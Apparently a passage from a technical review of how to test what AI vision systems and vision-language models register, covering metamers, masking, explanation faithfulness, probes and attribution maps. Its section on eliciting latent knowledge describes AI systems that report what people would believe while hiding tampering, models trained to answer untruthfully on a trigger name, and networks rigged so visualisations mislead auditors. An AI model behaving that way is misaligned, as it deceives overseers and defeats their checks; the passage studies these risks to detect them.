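Tausani and colleagues used this method to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, and asked 25 people to recognise the resulting pictures. As in the earlier work, the adversarially trained network's pictures were easier to recognise when the search maximised differences in the pixels. When the search maximised differences at deeper layers, that network's pictures became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier, so the advantage shrank. The benefit of adversarial training seems to depend on which kind of change the tester examines. The broader conclusion that networks ignore differences that matter to people still holds.

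Two differences make the recognition rates hard to compare directly with those for metamers. First, the image generator learned from natural pictures, so its output tends to look natural. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided such help because they had found that even a simple preference for smooth pictures made one network's metamers more recognisable. Second, Stretch-and-Squeeze matches one category's score instead of a whole layer, which is a looser condition. In a check on 77 categories, with differences measured in pixels, that score was on average 34% below the reference.

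### Minimal images

Another way to search is to remove information from an image instead of altering it. In the cropping study by Ullman and colleagues, the minimal image was the last version of a photograph that at least half of the people could name. The recognition gap is how much the share of people who can name the image drops between the minimal image and the next version. If 90% of people can name the minimal image and 20% can name the next version, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

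On these crops, the average gap was 0.71 for people and much smaller for machines. When Funke and colleagues instead chose the crops based on where a network itself failed, the network's gap was 0.99. In one picture of a pair of glasses, the network's probability for the right answer fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

The search method in the original comparison favoured a large human gap. The search stops where human recognition falls below half, so human recognition must drop at that step. A machine's limit will usually be elsewhere, so at the human limit it may recognise both versions or neither, and either way its gap will be small. When a machine search chose the crops instead, Srivastava and colleagues found a low gap for people and a moderately high one for a network.

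The figure of 0.99 measures one network's confidence, while 0.71 is a share of many people, so 0.99 doesn't show that the network is more sensitive than people either. If each person had an abrupt limit but at a slightly different crop, the group's drop would still look gradual. Funke and colleagues also defined the drop more strictly, measuring it to the most recognisable of the next crops, whereas Ullman and colleagues had used the least recognisable.

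The original finding now supports only the claim that people and machines need different fragments of a picture. That difference could still matter for a car that sees only part of a stop sign behind a lorry. To test for the difference, a hospital or carmaker would have to run the search twice, once with people setting the limit and once with the system setting it.

### What a search can prove

A search program can find images that a system labels strangely, but confirming that people would label them differently requires testing people. In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, participants tended to reject the network's label in favour of a random one for only 3 of the 48 fooling images. These three images show the clearest disagreement between people and the network, and nobody knew before the experiment which images they would be.

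One confirmed disagreement refutes a general claim, such as the claim that a system ignores only what people ignore. Feather and colleagues conclude that a network is ruled out as a description of human perception if people can't recognise its metamers. But a disagreement doesn't show how often the system will fail in use. The program selects for unusual pictures, so the share of its candidates that cause errors has no fixed relation to the error rate on the road.

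Finding no such image proves much less. The search doesn't support the 3/*n* bound that a random sample with no differences would, because its pictures don't come from the supply that the system will receive. It may have started in the wrong place or stopped too early, or its image generator may have been unable to draw a picture that would have revealed a difference. Some systems also pass for trivial reasons. A program that only copied its input would pass the metamer test, because only the original picture would match, but it couldn't recognise anything.

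A tester can judge how much to trust a search that finds no faults by running the same search on a system with a known fault. For example, the tester could train an open model to recognise stop signs by colour alone and check whether the search finds a blue stop sign. If it doesn't, the search's failure to find faults in a commercial product means very little. If it does, finding no faults in the product is some evidence against that kind of fault, but not against others.

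## What the system says it saw

Searching for revealing images can take thousands of queries. With a vision-language model, a tester can also ask what is in a picture, where in the picture it is, how certain the answer is and what the answer is based on. The replies take little effort to collect and are easy to read, but the model learned from text how such replies usually sound. Models can fluently describe images that nobody sent, so a fluent description alone is weak evidence of what a model registered.

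A reply such as "There is a stop sign on the left, which I recognised by its shape" contains a claim about the scene and a claim about the model. Anyone with the photograph can check whether there is a stop sign on the left, but it takes an experiment to check whether the model relied on the sign's shape.

### Descriptions, follow-up answers and confidence

A tester can cover parts of a picture to find out which ones a description depends on. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) describes such a test with 200 pictures, in which a mask covered about a third of each in one of three positions. Sixty people and several models described the masked pictures, and the researchers compared these descriptions with descriptions of the full pictures. If covering the left third changes people's descriptions a lot but barely changes a model's, the people and the model relied on different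 parts of the scene.

Answers to follow-up questions are harder to interpret. A human witness answers from memory, but a model usually still has the picture and can process it again. Suppose a model leaves a cyclist out of its first description, then answers "yes" to "Is there a cyclist?" It may have found the cyclist when prompted, or it may tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Asking the same question about a street without a cyclist helps distinguish these explanations.

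Stated confidence can be informative in capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a language model's belief about each case from many different answers, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace them. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. This work used text, and it measured whether a stated probability fits the model's other answers, which can all be wrong together. To trust a confidence of 90% about road signs, a tester has to check that about 90% of the answers given with that confidence are right.

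*VAUQ* (2026) estimates a vision-language model's uncertainty by masking part of the picture instead of relying on the model's own statements. Masking the region with the evidence gave better estimates than blanking the whole picture.

### What a narrow question leaves out

A report can also be accurate but incomplete. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as air trapped around a lung. Four language models received each scenario with three alternative instructions: provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, report only the nodule, or report every significant finding. Two language models judged whether each reply mentioned the second finding.

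The scenarios were text, so they tested reporting, not vision. For a visual version, Shin made 48 pictures by pasting a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right side of 12 chest images. The models had to either count pairs of ribs or describe everything in the picture, including anything unexpected.

| Model | Second finding mentioned in the nodule work-up | Star mentioned while counting ribs |
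|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

With the open instruction, the models mentioned the second finding almost every time and the star in 79% to 96% of cases. When told to report only the nodule, they never mentioned the second finding.

Shin calls the difference the inattentional gap and calculates it only from items the model reported when asked openly. If a model reports the star in 20 of 24 pictures when asked openly, and in 5 of those 20 while counting ribs, the gap is 15/20, or 75%. The other four pictures don't count, because the model may have been unable to detect the star in them.

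Some open reports could have been false alarms. When asked openly about images without a star or disc, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time, though all four models distinguished the two kinds of image better than chance. Two of the 12 original images were not X-rays and two pairs were duplicates, but correcting for this didn't change the direction of any comparison.

Models differ in how often they omit the second finding. On 24 of the text scenarios, GPT-5 left it out of every usable reply to a narrow instruction, although only nine scenarios gave usable replies for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and in 96% even when the instruction forbade other findings and counted any mention of them as a failure.

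One objection is that the models were just following instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause such omissions in people. In an earlier study, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to it. The objection still holds for the instruction to report only the nodule, since the user asked for nothing else. It is weaker for the detailed work-up, because a doctor who asks for one would want to hear about a collapsed lung.

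A missing report therefore doesn't show that the system failed to register something. The open report also doesn't prove that the system registered the star during the narrow task, because the two replies come from separate runs. A tester could compare the rib counts for the same image with and without the star. If adding the star changes the count, the star affected the system's answer even though the system never mentioned it, but an unchanged count wouldn't show whether the system registered the star.

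A second check can catch many omissions. Shin gave another model the original scenario and the narrow report, and asked it to name anything critical that the report left out. The second model identified the omitted finding in all 24 scenarios and raised false alerts in 3 of 24 others that had no second finding. It worked from a written description, so it might do worse if it had to find the problem in an image.

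### Does the stated evidence drive the answer?

Many vision-language models write out their reasoning, sometimes with boxes around the parts of the picture they cite. An explanation is faithful if the evidence it gives is what produced the answer. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, even when the answer is right. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models' answers diverges from how well their reasoning steps are grounded in the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that models which mix pieces of the image into their written reasoning largely ignore those pieces.

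One test is to remove the evidence a system cites. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small models to answer questions about videos and to cite a box and a time for every step. They then blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many right answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames, because blacking out any part of a frame can disturb a model.

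| What they blacked out | Computer-generated videos (CLEVRER) | Real videos (NExT-QA) |
|---|---|---|
| The cited boxes | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Equal boxes elsewhere | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| The named things, in every frame | not tested | 10.2% |
| Equal boxes elsewhere, in every frame | not tested | 5.5% |

On the real videos, the answers hardly depended on the cited boxes. An ordinary check of whether the boxes were in the right place would have missed this, because they matched an object detector's boxes about 60% of the time, compared with less than 20% for randomly placed boxes. Even when Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy counted only answers whose boxes all matched, the difference from the control stayed close to zero.

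The models may still have used the things they named. A citation typically covered two of the 16 frames, while the named thing was visible in about 14, so a model could find the same information elsewhere in the video. The last two rows of the table support this explanation, though they come from only two models. The training also did little to tie the answers to the boxes, because it paired the same reasoning steps with both a right and a wrong answer.

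Even the result for the computer-generated videos doesn't show that the models reached their answers through the written reasoning. The citations pointed to evidence that mattered, but models that wrote no reasoning depended on the same parts of the videos, so the models might have used that evidence even if they had written nothing.

In a still image, a model cannot recover covered evidence from other frames. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports that one model, tested on 524 questions with known evidence regions, scored 37.0% with the evidence covered and 59.2% with an equal area covered elsewhere. The difference was largest, at 38.7 points, for questions about a single small object. Because the benchmarks supplied the regions, the test shows that the model needed the evidence but not whether it would have cited it.

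The reverse test checks whether the cited region is enough to produce the answer. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (2025) blacks out everything except the cited region and repeats the question. If the system still answers "stop sign" when only the sign is visible, the sign may have been enough. The tester should also send a completely black image, in case the wording of the question alone produces the answer.

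Another test checks whether a model's explanation mentions the things that affected its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from each of several thousand photographs, then measured how much the removal shifted the probabilities that eight open models gave to the possible answers. The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/2, or 0.3.

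Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. The average correlation between shift and mention was only 0.20 and 0.13 on the two datasets when models wrote their reasoning before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards. The correlation may be higher for later explanations because a model that has already answered can pick objects that fit its answer, so it doesn't mean that these explanations describe how the model reached that answer.

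Some of the weakness comes from the test itself. A manual check found that about 12% of the edits or their descriptions were wrong, which would tend to lower the correlations. But the editing alone doesn't explain the shifts. For one model that answered first, removing an object caused an average shift of 0.096, compared with 0.035 when photographs were passed through the editor without removing anything.

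A simpler score from the same experiments averaged between 0.90 and 0.95. It counts a failure only when removing an object changes the top answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object, so it can be high just because few answers change. If removing an object changed 10 answers out of 100, and the explanations mentioned it in none of those 10 cases, the score would still be 0.90. A supplier who reports a faithfulness score should therefore also report how many answers changed.

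### The guarded vault

In all these tests, someone knows what the picture contains. Verification is harder when the system has information that people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then chooses actions whose forecasts look good to a person. In some of those forecasts, the diamond appears safe only because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so it has information about the theft that a person watching the video lacks.

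The owners could add a part called a reporter and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can only mark its answers where they know the truth. Two different reporters would get all those cases right: a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's information into words, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when the video deceives people, and in those cases the owners can't tell which answer is right. If the people who mark the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

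The same could happen with a real sensor. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Its operator receives both feeds but can't interpret the LiDAR points. If people marked the drone's training answers using only the camera feed, it might learn to report what a person would see there. In fog, it might then report a clear path even though its LiDAR had detected a wall.

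### Proposed answers and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator, and describe a case in which each might fail.

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person secretly tampers with the vault and marks the answers | A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would be wrong | The reporter simulates a viewer who checks for every trick people know, and misses tricks they don't |
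| AI assistants teach people more before they mark answers | People could recognise more tricks | The predictor may learn things that would cost far too much to explain |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person seems complicated | Translating from a huge predictor may be even more complicated |
| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person's reasoning takes time | That reasoning may be quick in the training cases |
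| Penalise reporters that wait for the finished forecast | The simulator needs to know what the video will show | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice a theft |
| Compare answers about similar scenes | The simulator reports tampering only where people can see it | A reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent |

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible system that would defeat it, however unlikely, because they want a method that works in the worst case. The counterexamples in the table therefore don't show that the proposals would usually fail.

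The Alignment Research Center also held a competition for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a strategy that considers two situations with identical videos, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so the strategy rewards reporters that respond to what actually happened. A later approach, described in the Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, uses how a forecast arises to try to tell whether the diamond is safe or only appears to be. Both approaches require access to more than the system's final answers.

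Another objection is that the predictor may not "know" about the diamond at all. *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem can be solved only if something in the predictor corresponds to what people mean by the diamond. Otherwise a direct translator would have nothing to translate. This assumption is easier to accept for a wall in front of a drone than for an abstract judgement, such as whether a street feels safe.

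### What later work found

Friedl and colleagues modelled the problem mathematically and proved two results. First, if the people or programs marking the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible under that marking will reproduce those mistakes. Second, even perfect marking during training doesn't guarantee honesty. If the markers would be wrong in some other situation, training that looks only at behaviour may produce a system that gives the answers they would accept.

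Like the underdetermination argument, the second result shows only what is possible. It doesn't cover training that also uses information about the system's internals. The model assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which avoids the objection about the diamond.

Experiments have had some success in simpler settings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the vault as short computer programs. In some, the code removes the diamond and changes a function so that a printed check still shows the diamond. The task was to detect such cases without any labeled examples of successful tampering. The paper's methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

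Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Using probes that read the models' internal states, they recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful answering, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes. This is encouraging, but the models had also learned to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice", so the experiment ensured that the right answers were available inside them.

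An outside tester may not always need internal access. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Both black-box methods and methods that read the model's internals recovered the word. But a single word is a simple secret, and the hints were meant to point to it, whereas a system that repeats what people would believe gives no such hints.

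More recent proposals change the training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report information the model holds. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a model to evaluators of varying quality, then prompts it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The second method depends on the model generalizing to a better evaluator than any seen in training, and nobody can grade those answers.

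None of these experiments used a deceived camera, but a tester can create a similar situation with a real perception system. A hospital could collect scans that its radiologists read as normal but that later turned out to contain a tumour. If a system that learned from radiologists' reports finds these tumours, it is doing more than repeating what those radiologists would have written. If it answers "normal", its answers alone don't show whether it missed the tumours or detected them and answered as a radiologist would.

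## Interpretability methods and their limits

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a system produces its answers, mostly by studying the numbers inside it. Their work could help show, for example, whether a system missed a tumour or detected it without reporting it. Of the methods below, only masking maps work with black-box access.

| Method | Access needed | What it could add to outside tests |
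|---|---|---|
| Masking map | scores, or final answers to many masked copies | where in the picture the evidence lies, without a guess in advance |
| Gradient map | weights | the same, with far fewer runs |
| Probe | internal representations | whether information missing from the answer is present inside |
| Intervention | the ability to change internal representations during a run | whether that information affects the answer |
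| Feature visualisation | weights | what kind of pattern one part of the network responds to |
| Sparse autoencoder | internal representations of many pictures | a list of features the network may be using |
| Comparison of representations | internal representations of the same pictures | whether two systems, or a system and a brain, treat the same pictures as alike |

### Maps from masked pictures

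An attribution map shows which parts of an image most affected a model's output. A tester who covers a stop sign and runs the model again must already suspect that the sign matters. *RISE* (2018), a method from Petsiuk and colleagues, avoids this by covering random parts of the image many times. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains, a pixel's importance is essentially the model's average score over all the masked images in which that pixel is visible.

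Suppose a tester divides a photograph into four quarters. The sky is at the top left, the stop sign at the top right, the road at the bottom left and the junction at the bottom right. There are six ways to show two quarters and black out the others, and the system returns these scores for "stop sign":

| Visible quarters | Score |
|---|---|
| Sky and sign | 0.70 |
| Sky and road | 0.05 |
| Sky and junction | 0.30 |
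| Sign and road | 0.70 |
| Sign and junction | 0.95 |
| Road and junction | 0.30 |

The sign is visible in three of these pictures, so its importance is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 3, or 0.78. The junction gets 0.52, and the sky and the road get 0.35 each. Two of the three pictures that show the sky also show the sign or the junction, so the sky's 0.35 doesn't mean that the system used the sky. Only the differences between quarters matter. If the system returns no scores, the tester can instead use the share of masked pictures it labels "stop sign".

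Averaging loses information about how cues combine. One system might score 0.9 whenever the sign or the junction is visible, and another only when both are. In the first system, the sign and the junction average 0.9 and the other quarters 0.6. In the second, the sign and the junction average 0.3 and the other quarters 0. The difference is 0.3 in both cases, so if the map's colours run from its lowest value to its highest, the two maps look identical. A tester should keep the six separate scores, because they would distinguish the two systems.

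Petsiuk and colleagues report that their saliency maps performed competitively on a test of whether a map points to the places people would choose. This is a doubtful measure of a map's accuracy, because if a system recognises stop signs by the junction, an accurate map should highlight the junction and fail the test.

### Maps from gradients

With access to the model's weights, a tester can calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel without masking anything. If the score is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of two pixels, the gradient is (3, 1), so the score is three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

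A network's gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to its input. Suppose a score rises in step with the redness of a sign until both reach 1, and then stays at 1 however red the sign gets. For a sign with a redness of 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would leave the sign blank even though the score depends entirely on its colour. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient on the way from a blank picture to the real one, then multiplies the average by the total change in the input. Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in redness gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole score.

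Other variants are meant to produce clearer pictures. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which produces sharp outlines. GradCAM takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels and gives a coarser map.

Researchers used to choose among these methods partly by how convincing the maps looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this was unsafe. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a map of what it relies on should change. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but the Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random.

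They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set but could only guess on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if they explained the answer. When they randomised several layers of a network, the integrated gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird, but the pixels it marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map.

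Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in an image without using the network, produces pictures strikingly similar to attribution maps. The neat outline of a tumour in an attribution map may therefore come from the scan and not from anything the network did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to systems that draw boxes around objects. Passing them is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the network's weights and still highlight the wrong place.

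### Testing maps on people

*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution maps by their effect on behaviour. An observer is shown only the pixels that a map ranks highest in each picture. If the observer finds the same pictures easy and hard as when shown them in full, those pixels probably contain what the observer uses. The method needs internal access only to the network that produces the map, so the observer can be a person, a monkey or a commercial product.

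In a comparison of 12 kinds of map on 11 networks, maps of one network made by different methods varied far more than maps made by one method from separately trained copies of the network. When a supplier shows a buyer a single map, the choice of method may therefore affect the map more than retraining the network would.

In one experiment, 56 people saw 40 pictures for a tenth of a second each and chose between two objects. Stripped-down versions of the pictures kept only pixels selected using maps from ConvNeXt, an image classifier, with gradients averaged over noisy copies of each picture. With 5% of the pixels visible, people were right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across pictures, accuracy on the stripped-down and full versions correlated at 0.40 or more. Showing only the whole object gave 93% accuracy but a correlation of 0.38, so people seem to use more than the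 object itself.

Bubbles, an older technique, finds the useful pixels by showing people random spots of a picture and recording which ones help. It needed about 36,000 trials for the same 40 pictures. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that their maps outperform it, which holds for accuracy, but the advantage in correlation could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). They also report that the best kind of map predicted people's behaviour significantly better than the worst (*p* = 0.009), but the test statistic they give corresponds to a *p* of about 0.06 at best.

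A high rank in this test doesn't guarantee that a map reflects the network. Guided Backpropagation came fifth of the 12 methods, ahead of the plain gradient, even though it had failed the random-weights test in 2018. Sharp outlines may simply help any observer recognise an object. The average correlations also ranged only from 0.66 to 0.73, so the order in the middle means little.

### What a probe can read

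An attribution map applies to an answer the system gave. To look for something the system didn't mention, a tester can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal representations. Suppose the question is whether a driving system registers cyclists. The tester runs thousands of street photographs through it, half of them with a cyclist, and records the activations at one layer. Training then gives each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is high when there is a cyclist. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the usual probe calculates:

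P(cyclist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

The tester checks the probe on new photographs. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could learn to find cyclists by itself, as it could from the original photographs, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Casper and colleagues argue that a probe's failure can also be informative. Suppose a language model might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against flattery than any number of neutral replies. Similarly, if probes can't find a scan's tumour represented anywhere in the network, the system probably missed it. The strength of this evidence depends on how thorough the search was, because a different probe might have succeeded.

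A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. Shadows affect many activations, so a probe could probably read the time of day from a network whose answers about road signs are the same at noon and at dusk. A probe trained to detect cyclists may also learn to detect city centres instead, if most of the cyclists in its training photographs are there.

### Looking for mirages inside the network

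*Mirage Probes* used this method to look for signs of mirages in replies about real pictures. It labelled a reply "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and sound if the model instead expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. It discarded the cases in between.

To keep the probes from learning only which topics produce mirages, they had another model reword each question four times. They then looked for pairs in which the picture was the same but one wording led to a mirage-like reply and the other to a sound one. They trained probes on these pairs and tested them on other replies, half of each kind. As a check, they also trained a classifier on only the words of the replies. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for two open models, using activations from the main stream that runs through each model's layers.

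| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75 | 65 | 68 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words only | 62 | 58 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | 72 | 58 | 57 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words only | 59 | 55 | 45 |

The probes did better than guessing and always did better than the text, so the internal states seem to contain some information that the text doesn't, but the advantage is sometimes small. Each test set had at most 100 replies, so a score on a single set has a margin of error of about ten points either way, though averaging over several sets narrows it somewhat. Simple probes scored between 57% and 81% across all the places the researchers looked. The researchers got the top figure by picking the part of the network with the best test score out of many, which favours lucky results.

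A second kind of probe, which received the activations with the picture minus the activations without it, reached 71% to 97%. But the labels also came from comparing the replies with and without the picture, and the activations were mostly averages over those replies. When the two replies are nearly identical, the difference between their activations should be small. The probe may therefore detect only that the replies differ, which an outside tester can see by reading them.

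The researchers also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. The model either answers from the wording of the question or forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. To tell these apart, they measured how much the wording of a question changed the log probability Ovis assigned to the right answer. The average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the wording typically multiplied the probability by 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and cut it by about a third on VQA-RAD.

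The wording of the questions can't easily explain correct answers on VQA-RAD, so the researchers infer that the model draws on imagined visual content there. But a habit of answering "yes" to yes-or-no questions could also produce the same answer with and without the picture. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis and call the whole result correlational.

### Changing what is inside

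A tester can find out whether a network uses the information that a probe can read by changing that information and seeing whether the answer changes. Ablation removes part of the internal representation. Steering adds to it, for example by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associates with cyclists. In activation patching, the tester runs the system on a photograph with and without a cyclist and copies some activations from one run into the other. If the system then brakes for a cyclist who isn't in the picture, those activations can affect its decision. *Mirage Probes* leaves all three techniques to future work, so nobody knows yet whether the signal it reports influences the replies.

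Interventions have limits similar to those of covering parts of a picture. A network is made up of small calculating elements called units. Suppose two units both carry the colour of a sign, and the network uses whichever is more active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a tester who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network ignores colour.

A large change to a network's activations can create a combination that no photograph would produce. If the network's answer then changes, the test shows that the intervention can force a different answer, as an adversarial example can, but not that the network works this way on the road. Patching activations from one real photograph's run into another's reduces this risk without removing it, because the mixture may still be unnatural. A fair test also needs a random change of the same size as a control.

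### Drawing what a unit responds to

All these methods require the tester to decide in advance what to look for. Feature visualisation instead searches for what a unit responds to without a list of candidates. A program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels to make one unit as active as possible. If the result is full of feathers, the unit presumably detects feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this inference fails. They took a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts, then trained a small classifier *E* to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the artificial pictures that arise during visualisation. They wired these into a new unit *A*, which works roughly like this:

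*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

Here *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. During visualisation, *E* is 0, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues could make the visualisations show anything, including the *Mona Lisa*, by adding a circuit like this to every unit in the last layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used another method to make all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, though the researchers don't know whether this is realistic.

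Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. Two photographs of cats activate many of the same units in a network, so a good visualisation of "cat" should activate them too. Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations mostly activate different units than photographs do. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a reliable visualisation without already knowing a lot about the network. They still consider the method useful for studying individual units, but it provides only weak evidence of how a system processes a street scene.

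### Several features in the same units

Even a reliable picture of one unit may not show one feature. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units could represent three features with the activations (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for octagonal and (−0.5, −0.87) for lettering. Neither unit stands for a single feature, but the pair of activations identifies the feature if only one is present. If all three are present, the activations add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is present. This therefore works only if few features are present at once.

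A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the features mixed together in a network's activations. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, sets all but the few largest to zero, and is trained to rebuild the original activations as accurately as possible from what remains. Ideally, each entry in the list then corresponds to one feature, which people can name by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

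In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered those features fairly well when few were present at once. For real networks, nobody has a list of true features to compare with. Liu and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, so a feature labelled "cyclist" may partly reflect one training run.

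Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision networks, including versions of DINO and CLIP. In most comparisons, one network's sparse features predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did, which the researchers call consistent with superposition. But some of the improvement could come from the training, which optimized the sparse features to reconstruct the other network's activations, or from having twice as many sparse features as activations. The experiment also doesn't show which features produced a particular answer, which a hospital or carmaker would need to know.

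### Comparing networks with each other and with brains

Testers without access to a system's internals can use its similarity judgements to learn which pictures it treats as alike. With access, they can measure this directly from its internal representations, and can also compare a network with a brain. In representational similarity analysis, researchers show both the same pictures, calculate how much each one's internal responses differ between every pair of pictures, and correlate the two lists of differences.

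Suppose a network's differences are 0.2 between fox and cat, 0.9 between fox and starfish, and 0.8 between cat and starfish, while the differences in a person's brain activity are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The fox and the cat are the most similar pair in both sets, but the other two pairs are in opposite order, so the rank correlation is 0.5. This comparison doesn't require linking individual units to parts of the brain. Linear encoding, a common alternative, does require such a link, and predicts the activity at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of the network's units.

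The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, compared neural networks with brain scans from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. They studied three brain pathways, which mainly handle object recognition (ventral), motion and social information (lateral), and visually guided action (dorsal). The table gives the scores of AlexNet, an older image classifier.

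| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

A network trained to name objects fits the action pathway best when measured by linear encoding. When measured by sparse component alignment, which Marvi and colleagues developed, it fits the recognition pathway three to four times as well as the others. Sparse component alignment splits the responses into a small number of components and checks whether two pictures activate the same one most strongly, so, unlike the other two measures, it depends on what particular groups of units respond to. Marvi and colleagues prefer their result partly because it agrees with what neuroscientists know about the pathways. That is reasonable, but it makes the measure less useful as an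 independent test of that knowledge. An untrained AlexNet also reached about half the trained network's scores on linear encoding.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, see little consensus on the right method for comparing models with brains. They propose measuring how much adjustment is needed to match the brains of two animals of the same species, then allowing exactly as much when matching a network to a brain. This resembles a noise ceiling, because the network only has to match a brain as well as another animal's brain can.

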